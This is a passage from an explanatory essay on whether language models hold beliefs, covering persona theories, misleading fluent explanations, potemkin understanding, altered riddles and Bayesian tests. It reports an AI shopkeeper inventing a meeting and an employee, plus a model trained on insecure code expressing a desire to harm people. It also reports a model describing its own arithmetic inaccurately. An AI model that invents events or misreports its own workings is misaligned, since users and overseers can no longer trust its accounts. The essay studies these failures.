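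The lecture and the newsletter are then two different games, so they don't conflict, just as two novels don't. But someone who wants to know who wrote *Hamlet* has to decide which game to learn from. Describing Italy as a boot is useful because Italy has that shape, and a chatbot's answer is useful only if something reliably connects its words to the facts. Mallory leaves it to others to say how far we should trust particular chatbots.

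Treating most props as speakers predicts nothing, as with the ant's trail in the sand, but treating a chatbot as a believer predicts many of its answers. Interpretationists would count a pretence that predicts this well as literally true. Mallory can reject that standard, but needs an argument for doing so, such as the argument that chatbots lack intentions. Mallory also limits the account to chatbots that existed in 2023, and allows that later ones might have intentions.

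### The library view

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues regard language models as a technology for passing on what people have written, like libraries and printing presses. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view bibliotechnism, and add that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's text passes on the views of the people whose writing the model learned from, so two of its texts can disagree without making the model inconsistent, just as two books in a library can.

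Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view against the objection that models write new sentences. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is about Shakespeare because the original is, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. A new sentence has no original, but they argue that its words inherit their meanings from human writing, and that the model learned from the same writing how to combine words intelligibly. If developers trained it on gibberish, it would write gibberish. A program that drew words at random could produce the sentence about Shakespeare only by chance.

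New names for new things are a harder problem for the library view. One example is "Marion Starlight", GPT-4's apparent name for Robespierre. In a stronger one, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts and uses those names to describe it. No author can have given the names their reference, since the picture didn't exist. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether anyone else's intentions could have done so:

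- The people who rated answers during post-training might have. But a model without that training could probably do the task too.
- The developers might have, just as a thermometer's maker intends its readings to stand for temperatures that no one has thought about. But two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's copy could name things.
- The user might have, when she wrote the prompt. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
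- The reader might have. But if frogs evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before it rained, we could learn about the weather from them, and the croak still wouldn't be a word.

The puzzle disappears if the model itself intends the names to refer to parts of its picture, since people introduce names in the same way. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have attitudes. They also have some sympathy for defending the library view by denying that the new names refer to anything.

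Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't establish whose intention it is. The model doesn't carry the names over into its next conversation, so the intention could belong to the thread or to a character just as well as to the model. The library view may also still be right about the newsletter, if the model's arguments closely follow those of the Earl's real supporters.

### A speaker with one aim

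Goldstein and Levinstein consider a simpler answer, suggested by the school debater. Perhaps a model has one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and pursues it by saying things it doesn't believe. One believer would then have written both the lecture and the newsletter. An interpretationist should find this appealing, because she can explain both texts with a single coherent set of attitudes.

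It also changes what the texts are evidence for. If the model writes whatever will please its reader, the newsletter is evidence that the model has beliefs about what the Earl's supporters say, but not that it agrees with them. The interpreter again has to separate belief from desire, as she did with Karl's umbrella. She should give most weight to occasions when the user plainly wants the truth, because the model can then please him only by saying what it believes.

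The suggestion fits a pretrained model badly, since the model has not been trained to please anyone. Saying that it wants to write whatever is likely to come next just adds a desire to the imitation explanation. The suggestion is more plausible after post-training. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman describe chatbots as tending to be helpful, honest and harmless, with further goals supplied by the prompt. But Goldstein and Levinstein do not think the evidence that models act on stable goals is decisive.

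### What post-training changes

In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) say that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, which they call personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, into the default character, and users mostly talk to it. Marks et al. freely attribute beliefs to the Assistant but are more cautious about attributing them to the model, much as we might discuss what a character in a novel believes without attributing beliefs to the book.

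On this account, post-training works much like the clues in the Shakespeare example. Each training example makes the model give more weight to characters who would have answered that way. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to say that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Other researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code, and in unrelated conversations it expressed a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code, because a helpful character would also write it when asked. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising him for playing a bully in a school play. They think it is somewhat too strong to say that post-training only provides such clues.

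The model's answer that the United States has 38 states is hard to explain if beliefs belong only to the model. Its further training was about birds and included no corrections about American history, so it had no reason to change its belief about the number of states. The answer makes much more sense as the belief of a nineteenth-century speaker.

Once a model has a default character, an interpreter can start with that character's beliefs. If a user asks who wrote *Hamlet*, the Assistant says Shakespeare. If she asks for an article arguing that the Earl of Oxford wrote it, the Assistant can write one without changing its mind, just as a debater can argue for an assigned side.

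But the Assistant doesn't account for everything a model writes. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. It wrote the rest of a computer file in which the sentence might have appeared, as a pretrained model would. In another test, the Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote as the user. The researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability question and a plan to poison a city's water supply, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the message with the result that led to the probability question 88 per cent of the time and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the pretrained model typically gave each result a probability of about one half.

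Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle whether the model has goals apart from those of its characters. They describe one view in which the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own, and an opposite view in which it is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask.

When a text contains an error, it can also be unclear who is mistaken. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may believe it too. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it agreed in its preliminary reasoning, answered that the equation was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was true. They suspect that the model was trying to portray someone who is knowledgeable but tends to answer "no" to such questions. An interpretationist can treat the wrong answer like a slip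 of the tongue, which a person's beliefs don't explain either.

### How stable is the default character?

Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments by Lu and colleagues (2026) on three openly available models. The researchers had each model answer questions in 275 roles, such as analyst, bohemian and ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. In all three models, the biggest difference between roles was how much they resembled the usual assistant, with teachers and librarians at one end and ghosts and demons at the other. The researchers could then track a model's position on this scale during a conversation. When a conversation with Qwen 3 32B gradually turned to the model's own experience, its activations moved steadily away from the assistant end, and it began to produce claims that it was conscious. These claims stopped when the researchers limited how far the activations could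 drift. The default character therefore seems fairly stable in ordinary use, but sustained pressure can displace it.

Beckmann and Butlin also tested what makes a displaced character persist. In a conversation of this kind, they altered the stored activations from the model's earlier turns by about 15 per cent without changing the transcript. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the alteration and a "language model" every time with it. The results, which they call preliminary, suggest that the transcript alone doesn't determine which character is speaking.

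They conclude that the believer might be the model as it operates in one character, rather than the whole model or the whole thread. A conversation in which the character changes enough would then contain two believers, one after the other. They mention Phineas Gage as a counterexample. He was a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but we still count him as one man. The new character in a conversation likewise has access to what the model stored while the old one was speaking.

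They report two further results that concern belief more directly. Lampinen and colleagues found that an internal direction that marks claims as true or false can change with the character the model plays. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that when a model convincingly plays a historical figure, such as Darwin, its internal marks of truth stay largely the same. They change more when narrow training, such as training on insecure code, has made the model broadly malicious. If these findings hold up, they could help an interpreter decide whether the newsletter expresses a belief. If the model still internally marks Shakespeare's authorship as true, she has good reason to treat the article as the Assistant's work and not as its opinion. If it now marks the Earl's authorship as true, she has some reason to attribute that belief to the character now speaking, but she shouldn't expect to find it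 in the model's next conversation.

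## When does fluent text mislead readers about what a model believes?

Most readers can't look inside a model for signs that it treats a statement as true, so they have to rely on its text. They tend to judge that text as they would a person's, taking a clear explanation as a sign that the writer understands the subject. This inference usually works for people, but researchers have documented several ways it fails for language models.

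### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They built a second, more readable network that approximately reproduces the model's activations. Each part of this network, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then worked out which features affected which others as the model produced the answer.

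Researchers found that the model uses two parallel calculations to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schoolchildren learn this method, but the trace showed a different one. A trace of this longer conversation showed the same features producing the sum, so the model had not switched methods.

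Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch between how the model adds and how it explains addition arises because it learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by simulating the explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its answers were correct. Training did not require the explanations to describe how the model adds.

A charitable interpreter would take the model's explanation as an honest report and conclude that the model believes it carried the 1. Imitation is a better explanation. If the model is describing how a person would have done the sum, it would give the same description however it computed the answer. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that these models add by rotating one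 number's position by the amount of the other. If asked how they add, those models would presumably also describe carrying, since they learned from similar textbooks.

A reader who believes that a model adds the schoolbook way, working from right to left and carrying, may also expect the wrong mistakes. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models that add longer numbers look only one digit ahead for a carry. For example, 147 + 255 is 402. A model that writes its answer one digit at a time has to produce the first digit before the others. Looking one digit ahead gives 4 + 5 = 9, which has no carry, but the carry from 7 + 5 turns this 9 into a 10. Because the model doesn't look far enough ahead to include that carry, it may begin its answer with a 3. Someone using the schoolbook method would have no special trouble with this sum.

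But the explanation misleads only about the method. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 also helps the model in tasks that don't look like arithmetic. It is active when the model predicts the end time of a measurement in an astronomical table, and when it works out the year of a journal article from the volume number. Volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and when the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 to a 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. An interpreter who credits the model with knowing how to add will predict its outputs well in all these settings, and goes wrong only if she also credits it with knowing how it adds.

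This single case shows that a model can describe its own workings fluently but wrongly, though Lindsey and colleagues do not claim to know how often this happens. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they studied the model through a simplified stand-in.

### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, order stock, set prices, keep notes and chat with customers. Its instructions described it as a digital agent that owned a vending machine and relied on people from a company called Andon Labs for any physical work.

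On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius wrote that it might find another restocking service, and that it had signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to the company's security team.

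Claudius then wrote in its notes that it had met the security team and been told that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave the same explanation to the puzzled staff and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what set the episode off, and admits that parts of the setup were deceptive. For example, Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using the chat program Slack. Imitation can still explain much of what Claudius wrote, and the episode looks like role play that nobody had requested. Almost everyone who has written about running a shop has had a body and could sign a contract or deliver a parcel. A model writing as a human shopkeeper would be expected to mention human details, such as owning a tie.

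For about a day, what Claudius wrote about itself affected what it did, as a belief would. It emailed security, which a reader who dismissed its claims as mere words would not have expected. But it responded to evidence much less like a believer would. It claimed to have a body even though its own instructions contradicted this, and it dropped the claim after a meeting that it had made up.

A duller example from the shop probably matters more to people who rely on such systems. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a 25 per cent discount when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point, and after further discussion it announced a plan to drop discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. If a human manager had written those messages, her colleagues would have concluded that she now thought the discounts were a mistake,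 and they would have stopped asking for them.

Forgetting may be partly to blame. The full history of the shop was too long for the model to process at once, so it relied on notes, and Anthropic lists memory among its main difficulties. Claudius might have had the belief on Monday and lost it by Thursday. But readers could not tell from the message that the belief, if there was one, would be so short-lived.

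### Definition without use

Claudius agreed with a principle and then failed to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for the same failure on a larger scale. They argue that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept, even though one could ask endless questions about it, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways and good exam questions catch those mistakes. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku, writing one and judging other people's.

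They put this formally. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function f that assigns 1 to each piece of text it counts as valid, such as a correct definition or a genuine example, and 0 to every other. Let f* be the correct interpretation, and let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set S of test items such that

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

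People who misunderstand a concept will get at least one question wrong on such a test. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question correctly but still misunderstands the concept. (The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.) Potemkin understanding is possible only if models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't.

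Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the models tasks that used the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
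| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it does or doesn't fit the concept | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the actual share of errors. Guessing would get half of those questions right, so the researchers doubled the share to give guessing a score of 1. The models did well above chance, but were much less reliable than their definitions would suggest. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then produced words that didn't rhyme, and recognised that they didn't when asked.

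Failing to apply a concept doesn't always show a false belief about it. A man who has been deaf from birth can correctly believe that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme and still pick a word that only looks as if it rhymes. A model that learned about rhyme from spelling is in a similar position. This explanation is reasonable for some failures, but it doesn't fit the GPT-4o case very well, because the model could tell afterwards that the words did not rhyme.

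Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a consistent misunderstanding or no consistent understanding. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. The second answer contradicted the first about 32 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, about 31 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before it answers.

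However, DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the others at using the concepts, and it produced faulty examples 39 per cent of the time. An interpreter could reasonably say that it has stable but partly mistaken beliefs about these concepts. GPT-4o's answers are harder to explain with any single set of beliefs.

In a further test, the researchers had models write new questions about a concept, answer them and then grade their own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly said that two people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked this answer wrong. Someone who read only its first answer would have had no reason to expect the grading error.

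These results have two weaknesses. The researchers argue that people who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways, but they offer examples rather than scores from people who took the same tests. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

### The surgeon who is the boy's father

In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident. At the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, but many people miss this because they imagine surgeons as men.

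Shelly Soffer and colleagues changed the riddle to state that the boy's father is the surgeon, which removes the puzzle. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be the boy's mother, according to the AI Incident Database. The researchers ran each question ten times on seven models, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Mind Matters (2025), and found that the models often gave the answer expected for the familiar version. The questions also included medical ethics cases, such as one based on religious parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child.

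Models can make this mistake even when the prompt stresses that the surgeon is male. In a conversation that a user shared from Mistral AI's chatbot, the prompt described the surgeon as "emphatically male" and as the boy's father. The chatbot replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother, and added that the riddle challenges the assumption that surgeons are male. The programmer simonw (2025) posted a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4, given the same prompt, also began by explaining that the riddle plays on assumptions about gender roles.

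The Mistral answer is a clear example of misleading fluency. It would have been an excellent answer to the original riddle because it includes the solution, an explanation of why people miss it, and a sensible moral. A reader who skimmed the question would find nothing wrong with the answer. If a person had written it, readers would assume that person had read the question.

Newer models make the same kind of mistake. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is possible because Monday comes three days after Friday. The researchers gave both versions ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4,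 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with extended reasoning switched off. They also gave some of the riddles to 100 people.

| | Original riddles (% correct) | Altered riddles (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, on average | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped the least. Nearly all the errors on altered riddles came from answering as if the riddle had a trick.

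The researchers also checked for memorisation by giving the models the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asking them to continue it. Some models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and fail on the altered version.

These results are the opposite of what a charitable reader would expect. If a woman solves a riddle by working out that Friday is a horse, we assume she could also count three days from Friday to Monday. But when a model solves the harder riddle, that may be a sign that it has memorised the answer and will get the easier one wrong.

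Extended reasoning may help. The blogger chorrocks reports in *The Carwash Test, Part II* that DeepSeek's R1 model failed another riddle-like question in April 2026 but passed it in May, while models without reasoning switched on still failed. This was an informal test of one question, so it is weak evidence.

### Can readers tell when a model is wrong?

Mistakes like these would do less harm if readers could spot them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether they can, using 301 participants and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

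The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and took the probability it gave to "true".

The researchers then compared readers and models on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If readers on average give a group of answers an 80 per cent chance of being right, and 55 per cent are right, the readers are overconfident by 25 points. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who guessed would score 0.5.

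| Model | Discrimination by the model's confidence | Discrimination by readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal numbers carried quite a lot of information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached the readers. Readers were also badly calibrated. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they were overconfident.

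Readers were overconfident partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, so readers used to more accurate chatbots would guess too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

A second experiment varied the explanations, which began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long, some were short, and others gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34.

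Readers trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is not a meaningful difference. Readers mostly lacked the knowledge to check the reasoning in the explanations, so it did not help them catch errors. On the multiple-choice questions they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time, and when they chose a different one they did slightly worse than the model.

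Readers did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. The researchers selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. In these trials readers were better calibrated and better at telling which answers were right. The models' usual explanations were a problem because they seldom expressed doubt.

Fluent text can mislead readers about how strongly a model believes its answer. Steyvers and colleagues give an illustration in which a model assigns its chosen answer a probability of 0.46, while a reader of its explanation is 95 per cent confident that the answer is right. It is debatable whether a token probability is a degree of belief. But if the model believes its answer to any degree, 0.46 is a more plausible figure than the near-certainty that the text suggests.

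### From one right answer to the next

Readers also draw conclusions from a model's answers about how well it would answer questions they haven't asked. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this, using questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

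For most pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one did not change people's estimates of how it would do on the other. For example, seeing a model get a question about a television comedy right did not affect what people thought of its arithmetic. The exceptions were fairly predictable, and a small language model trained on people's responses could often identify which pairs would have an effect.

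Some of their reasonable inferences were wrong. After seeing a correct answer to the first question in each of these pairs, people became more confident about the second, but Llama 2 70B got the first right and the second wrong:

- It solved a problem in economics about income and saving, but failed on a line of basic arithmetic.
- It kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football match, but failed on an almost identical problem.
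- It knew that Hume based morality on sympathy, but couldn't say which was clearly wrong, stabbing a man in the heart or taking away a son's games because he skipped school.

The last pair shows what is odd about these failures. Few people have read Hume, and those who have all know that stabbing someone is worse than confiscating a game.

Vafa and colleagues point out that greater capability can make a model serve people worse. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. She sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem and concludes that it can do all mathematics. If she then gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong, even though it can do everything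 the first model can and more.

They also estimated how well people's expectations matched eight real models. The cost of a mistake affects the result, so they scored an expectation as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is the person's confidence that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the importance of avoiding wrong answers. Relying on the model brings an expected gain of b, and not relying on it brings α(1 − b). A person should therefore rely on it only if b is at least α/(1 + α). If α is 1, the threshold is 50 per cent, and if α is 99, it is 99 per cent.

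GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models at a threshold of 50 per cent, scoring 0.569, but worst at 99 per cent, scoring 0.379. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392 at the higher threshold. That gap is small, and Vafa and colleagues estimated people's expectations with their trained model, so the ranking shouldn't be given too much weight. Their explanation is still plausible. GPT-4 answers more questions correctly, which gives people more reason to trust it, and some of that trust spreads to questions it gets wrong.

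### Why good explanations are weaker evidence from a model

In all of these cases, readers rely on a connection, found in people, between what someone says and what they have done or can do. People who can explain how to carry a 1 have usually done many sums that way. People who can define a haiku have usually read some, and people who offer to turn up in a blazer can usually do so. A person could learn the words alone, but that takes effort and is seldom useful.

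A model can learn to write good explanations in pretraining because they are common in human writing. The ability that a good explanation normally indicates may be much rarer in that text, harder to learn from it, or absent altogether. Post-training may add to the problem. If the people who rate answers react as Steyvers's readers did, they will reward long, confident explanations whether or not the answers are right.

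The figures on potemkin understanding show how little a good definition can tell a reader. Suppose that a model can properly use only half of the 32 concepts. (This figure is invented.) It still defines 94.2 per cent of them correctly. Even if every faulty definition belonged to a concept it couldn't use, it would correctly define at least 88 per cent of those concepts:

(0.942 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.884

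A correct definition is at most about 1.13 times (1 / 0.884) as likely from a model that can use the concept as from one that can't. A reader who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the model could use the concept should therefore raise her estimate to at most about 53 per cent. A correct definition from a student is much stronger evidence, because students who can't use a concept usually can't define it either.

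Fluent text misleads readers most where a model could easily learn the words without what they normally indicate. A model's descriptions of itself are the extreme case. The training text contains countless accounts of how people add and what shopkeepers wear, but nobody could have written a correct account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds before someone traced its computation. Answers to famous questions can also mislead, because they appear many times in the training text and a model learns to give them to any question that looks similar.

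Fluent text can also mislead readers about obscure facts, because a model may supply the kind of word a sentence needs whether or not it has any information about the subject. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, and it continued with "Pickleball", since a sentence that starts like this nearly always ends with a sport. In the chat format, after post-training, its output was an apology that it could find no record of him. That answer is much less misleading and shows that developers can reduce the problem.

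Readers are most likely to be misled when they can't check the answer themselves, when the explanation is long and includes no hedges, and when they are using one success to decide whether to trust the model with a high-stakes task.

### When a charitable reading predicts well

Researchers have also examined models' internals and found some charitable readings to be correct. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". A charitable reader would say the model believes that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, while a critic would say it may have memorised a similar sentence.

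The researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The two beliefs that the reader attributed to the model therefore correspond to two steps that contribute to the answer. The researchers also found a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the critic was partly right.

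Lindsey and colleagues had a similar result with a medical case. They described a woman who was thirty weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked the model which other symptom to look for. The model suggested disturbed vision. A doctor who said this would probably suspect pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and they found features for pre-eclampsia active in the model although nobody had mentioned it. When they suppressed these features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a bile duct disorder, the other diagnosis it had represented. They stress that this was a textbook case, and that the traces for some other patients were harder to interpret.

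In these examples, the interpreter explains the model's answer by its beliefs about the subject, and these beliefs concern things that people often write about and usually get right. She doesn't rely on anything the model wrote about its own reasoning. The beliefs also predict how the answer will change if the question does. For example, replacing Dallas with Oakland changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento. A model that can do this hasn't just memorized the words of one familiar answer. Claude's addition also carries over to new contexts, since it works in tables and citations as well as in sums.

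### People misreport their reasoning too

One objection is that all this assumes a standard that people don't meet themselves. People often give confident but mistaken accounts of why they did something. Anthropic remarks in a summary of the research on Claude that even neuroscientists don't know in detail how their own brains work. People also apply concepts unevenly. Many students can recite the definition of a sunk cost and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. Fascendini and colleagues mention that children often overuse a strategy they have just learned, as the models did with riddles.

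The objection succeeds against anyone who concludes from these cases that models have no beliefs. A woman might work out 36 + 59 by adding 36 and 60 and subtracting 1, then say from habit that she carried the 1. We would think she was wrong about how she got the answer, but we wouldn't doubt that she believed it was 95. An interpretationist should treat Claude's answer the same way, provided the rest of its behaviour supports the belief.

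Readers may not be able to interpret a model's mistakes the way they interpret a person's. They have a lifetime's practice with human error and allow for it without noticing. They know, for example, that people who misjudge their own motives can generally still say whether they have a body. When a person misuses a concept, readers can often trace several mistakes to one false belief, such as that the second line of a haiku has eight syllables.

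The same approach might work for DeepSeek-R1, whose judgements about its own examples were consistent even when the examples were wrong. It works much less well for GPT-4o's judgements about the same concepts. In the altered riddles, the models' errors are easier to predict from the wording of the original riddle than from any false belief about surgeons or days of the week.

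## How can an interpreter tell belief from imitation?

A test result is evidence of belief over imitation only to the extent that the two lead us to expect different results. The altered riddles were informative because belief and imitation predicted different answers to them, whereas a system would get the original riddles right either way.

Biologists follow this rule with animals. Gilestro describes an experiment in which Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When later tested alone, the watchers rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the demonstrator move one further away. A bee merely copying would have rolled the ball it had seen move.

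### What a pass and a failure are worth

The rule has an exact form:

odds of belief after the test = odds before × P(result | belief) / P(result | imitation)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the result changes nothing.

Psychologists use the false-belief task to find out whether children can work out what someone else thinks. In the task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. A language model that answers correctly may have formed beliefs about what Sally has seen and reasoned from them, or it may only be giving the answer that usually follows this story. The story is in a great many textbooks, so a model that only imitates text should do as well as one that forms these beliefs.

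The researcher now changes the box to a glass one. Sally will see the marble in it as soon as she returns, so the right answer is the box, and an imitator that follows the familiar story will tend to say the basket. With some invented figures, the two questions compare like this:

| Question | Chance of a right answer, given belief | Chance of a right answer, given imitation | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure divides the odds by |
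|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Altered | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |

If each pass on an altered question triples the odds that the model holds the belief, five independent passes multiply those odds by 3^5, or 243. Someone who began at 10 to 1 against belief would end at about 24 to 1 in favour.

A failure is stronger evidence against belief than a pass is for it, because a believer rarely fails (0.7 / 0.1 = 7). Four passes and a failure still favour belief, by 81/7, or about 12. Three passes and two failures count slightly against it, since 27/49 is less than 1. Over a long run of such questions, the model would have to pass more than about 64 per cent for its results to favour belief. A score of 60 per cent would still be evidence for imitation, even though it is twice what the imitator would get.

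### Where the numbers could come from

Researchers can give the altered question to people to estimate the chance that a believer passes. The imitator's chance is harder to estimate because it depends on the kind of imitator. Knowing only that a system predicts the next token doesn't tell researchers how it will do on altered tasks, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a superficial pattern matcher should fail when a question looks the same and its right answer changes. Researchers could build such a pattern matcher, for example a program that finds the most similar question in a large body of text and copies its answer, and count how often it passes.

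Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, recommends much the same in general terms. We should consider how the behaviour came about according to each of our theories, and weight each explanation by how probable we think the theory is. If a model does something very unlikely under our favourite theory, we should also become less confident in that theory.

The figure of 243 assumes that an imitator that has passed one altered question is no more likely than before to pass the next. If there are several theories of imitation, that figure can be too high. Suppose an imitator is equally likely to be a shallow kind that passes 5 per cent of the time or a flexible kind that passes 55 per cent of the time. The average is still 30 per cent, so the first pass still multiplies the odds of belief by 3. But each pass also makes the flexible kind more probable, and a flexible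 imitator may well pass again. Five passes now have a probability of about 0.59 given belief and 0.025 given imitation, so they multiply the odds by only about 23.

A model that has learned the right answer for stories with glass boxes will pass five questions about glass boxes, so questions that share this template are in effect one test. A researcher would do better to alter the story in five unrelated ways. For example, Anne might telephone Sally to say that she has moved the marble, or Sally might have asked her to move it.

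### Can success count for nothing?

Some critics treat a model's failures as revealing and its successes as worthless. Probability theory doesn't allow this, because our present confidence has to equal the average of the confidence we expect to have after the test:

P(belief) = P(belief | pass) × P(pass) + P(belief | fail) × P(fail)

If failing the altered question above would lower the probability of belief, passing it must raise that probability. With even odds at the start, the chance of a pass is 0.6. A pass would raise the probability of belief to 0.75, and a failure would lower it to 0.125. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, which is the starting probability.

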